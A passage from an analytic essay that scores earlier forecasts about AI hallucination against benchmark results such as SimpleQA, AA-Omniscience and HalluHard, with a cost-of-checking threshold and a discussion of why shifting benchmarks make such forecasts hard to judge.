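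On hard questions without search, all four predictions were clearly false when they fell due. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, answered 75% of SimpleQA questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus, which led AA-Omniscience that November, got 31% of the questions wrong, and on HalluHard, published in February 2026, GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate was 54%. All three rates exceeded even the 20% allowance that Marcus attributed to Suleyman. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon got only 5% of AA-Omniscience questions wrong, largely because it declined to answer so many.

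Whether a user can stop checking depends on the stakes as well as on the error rate. Let p be the chance that an answer contains a fabrication, C the cost of checking it and D the damage if the user misses it. If a check always finds the fabrication, skipping it makes sense only when:

p < C / D

Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to check a memo, and a missed fabrication would do the firm damage equivalent to 400 hours of work. The threshold, C/D, is then 1%. Astra for Law, which had the top score in Artificial Analysis's legal test, makes about one material fabrication in 33 documents, or roughly 3%, so the lawyer should still check. For someone who wants dinner ideas, C/D may be above one half, and models passed that threshold years ago. "False" in the last column therefore refers to work where mistakes are expensive, which is also where employers would save most by dropping the check.

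Altman's remark contained a fourth testable claim, that people would no longer be talking about the problem, which was wrong. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) came out in the month when his two years ended. More than a year later, a panel discussion that Smith (2026) introduces in *AAAI presidential panel* covered why preventing false outputs "remains AI's toughest problem". His milder claim, that the problem would be in a much better place, is probably true by now, but it is so vague that it could hardly have proved false.

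### Why these forecasts are harder to score

Forecasts of fabrication lack a common unit like the hours of human work used in forecasts of task length. In 2023, NewsGuard prompted ChatGPT and Google's Bard with known falsehoods from the news, and the chatbots repeated between 80% and 98% of them. In another test that year, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited didn't exist. These figures measure different faults, so when someone promises to cut "the hallucination rate" in half, it's unclear which figure should fall.

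Researchers also make the tests harder as models improve. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard partly because models with web search had nearly reached the ceiling on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the questions are faulty. Artificial Analysis dropped the questions that had become too easy. Harder tests help tell new models apart, but they keep published fabrication rates high while the models get better. METR's suites change too, but a two-hour task is meant to represent the same amount of work in either version. There is no similar way to convert a rate on SimpleQA into one on HalluHard.

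A forecaster's score therefore depends on whether the judge uses faults known at the time of the forecast or faults found since. The widely cited faults that have faded, including invented references in literature reviews, lasted an average of about 16 months after they were published. Suleyman would do better on the prompts of 2023 than on the tests of 2026. The older prompts are fairer to him because he was talking about the faults he had seen, but the newer tests are more useful for deciding whether to trust a model today.

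One trader on Manifold proposed a much better way to settle the 2028 question. A product would pass if it attempted more than half of SimpleQA and got no more than about 3% wrong. The minimum share of attempts prevents a system from passing by declining every question. With search allowed, GPT-5 got at most 4.9% wrong, and some of those errors may reflect faulty questions, so it may already have come close to passing in 2025. A forecast about what models know without search could instead use AA-Omniscience v1.1, which is mostly private, and require at least 60% right and no more than 3% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly misses both thresholds, with 59% right and 5% wrong.
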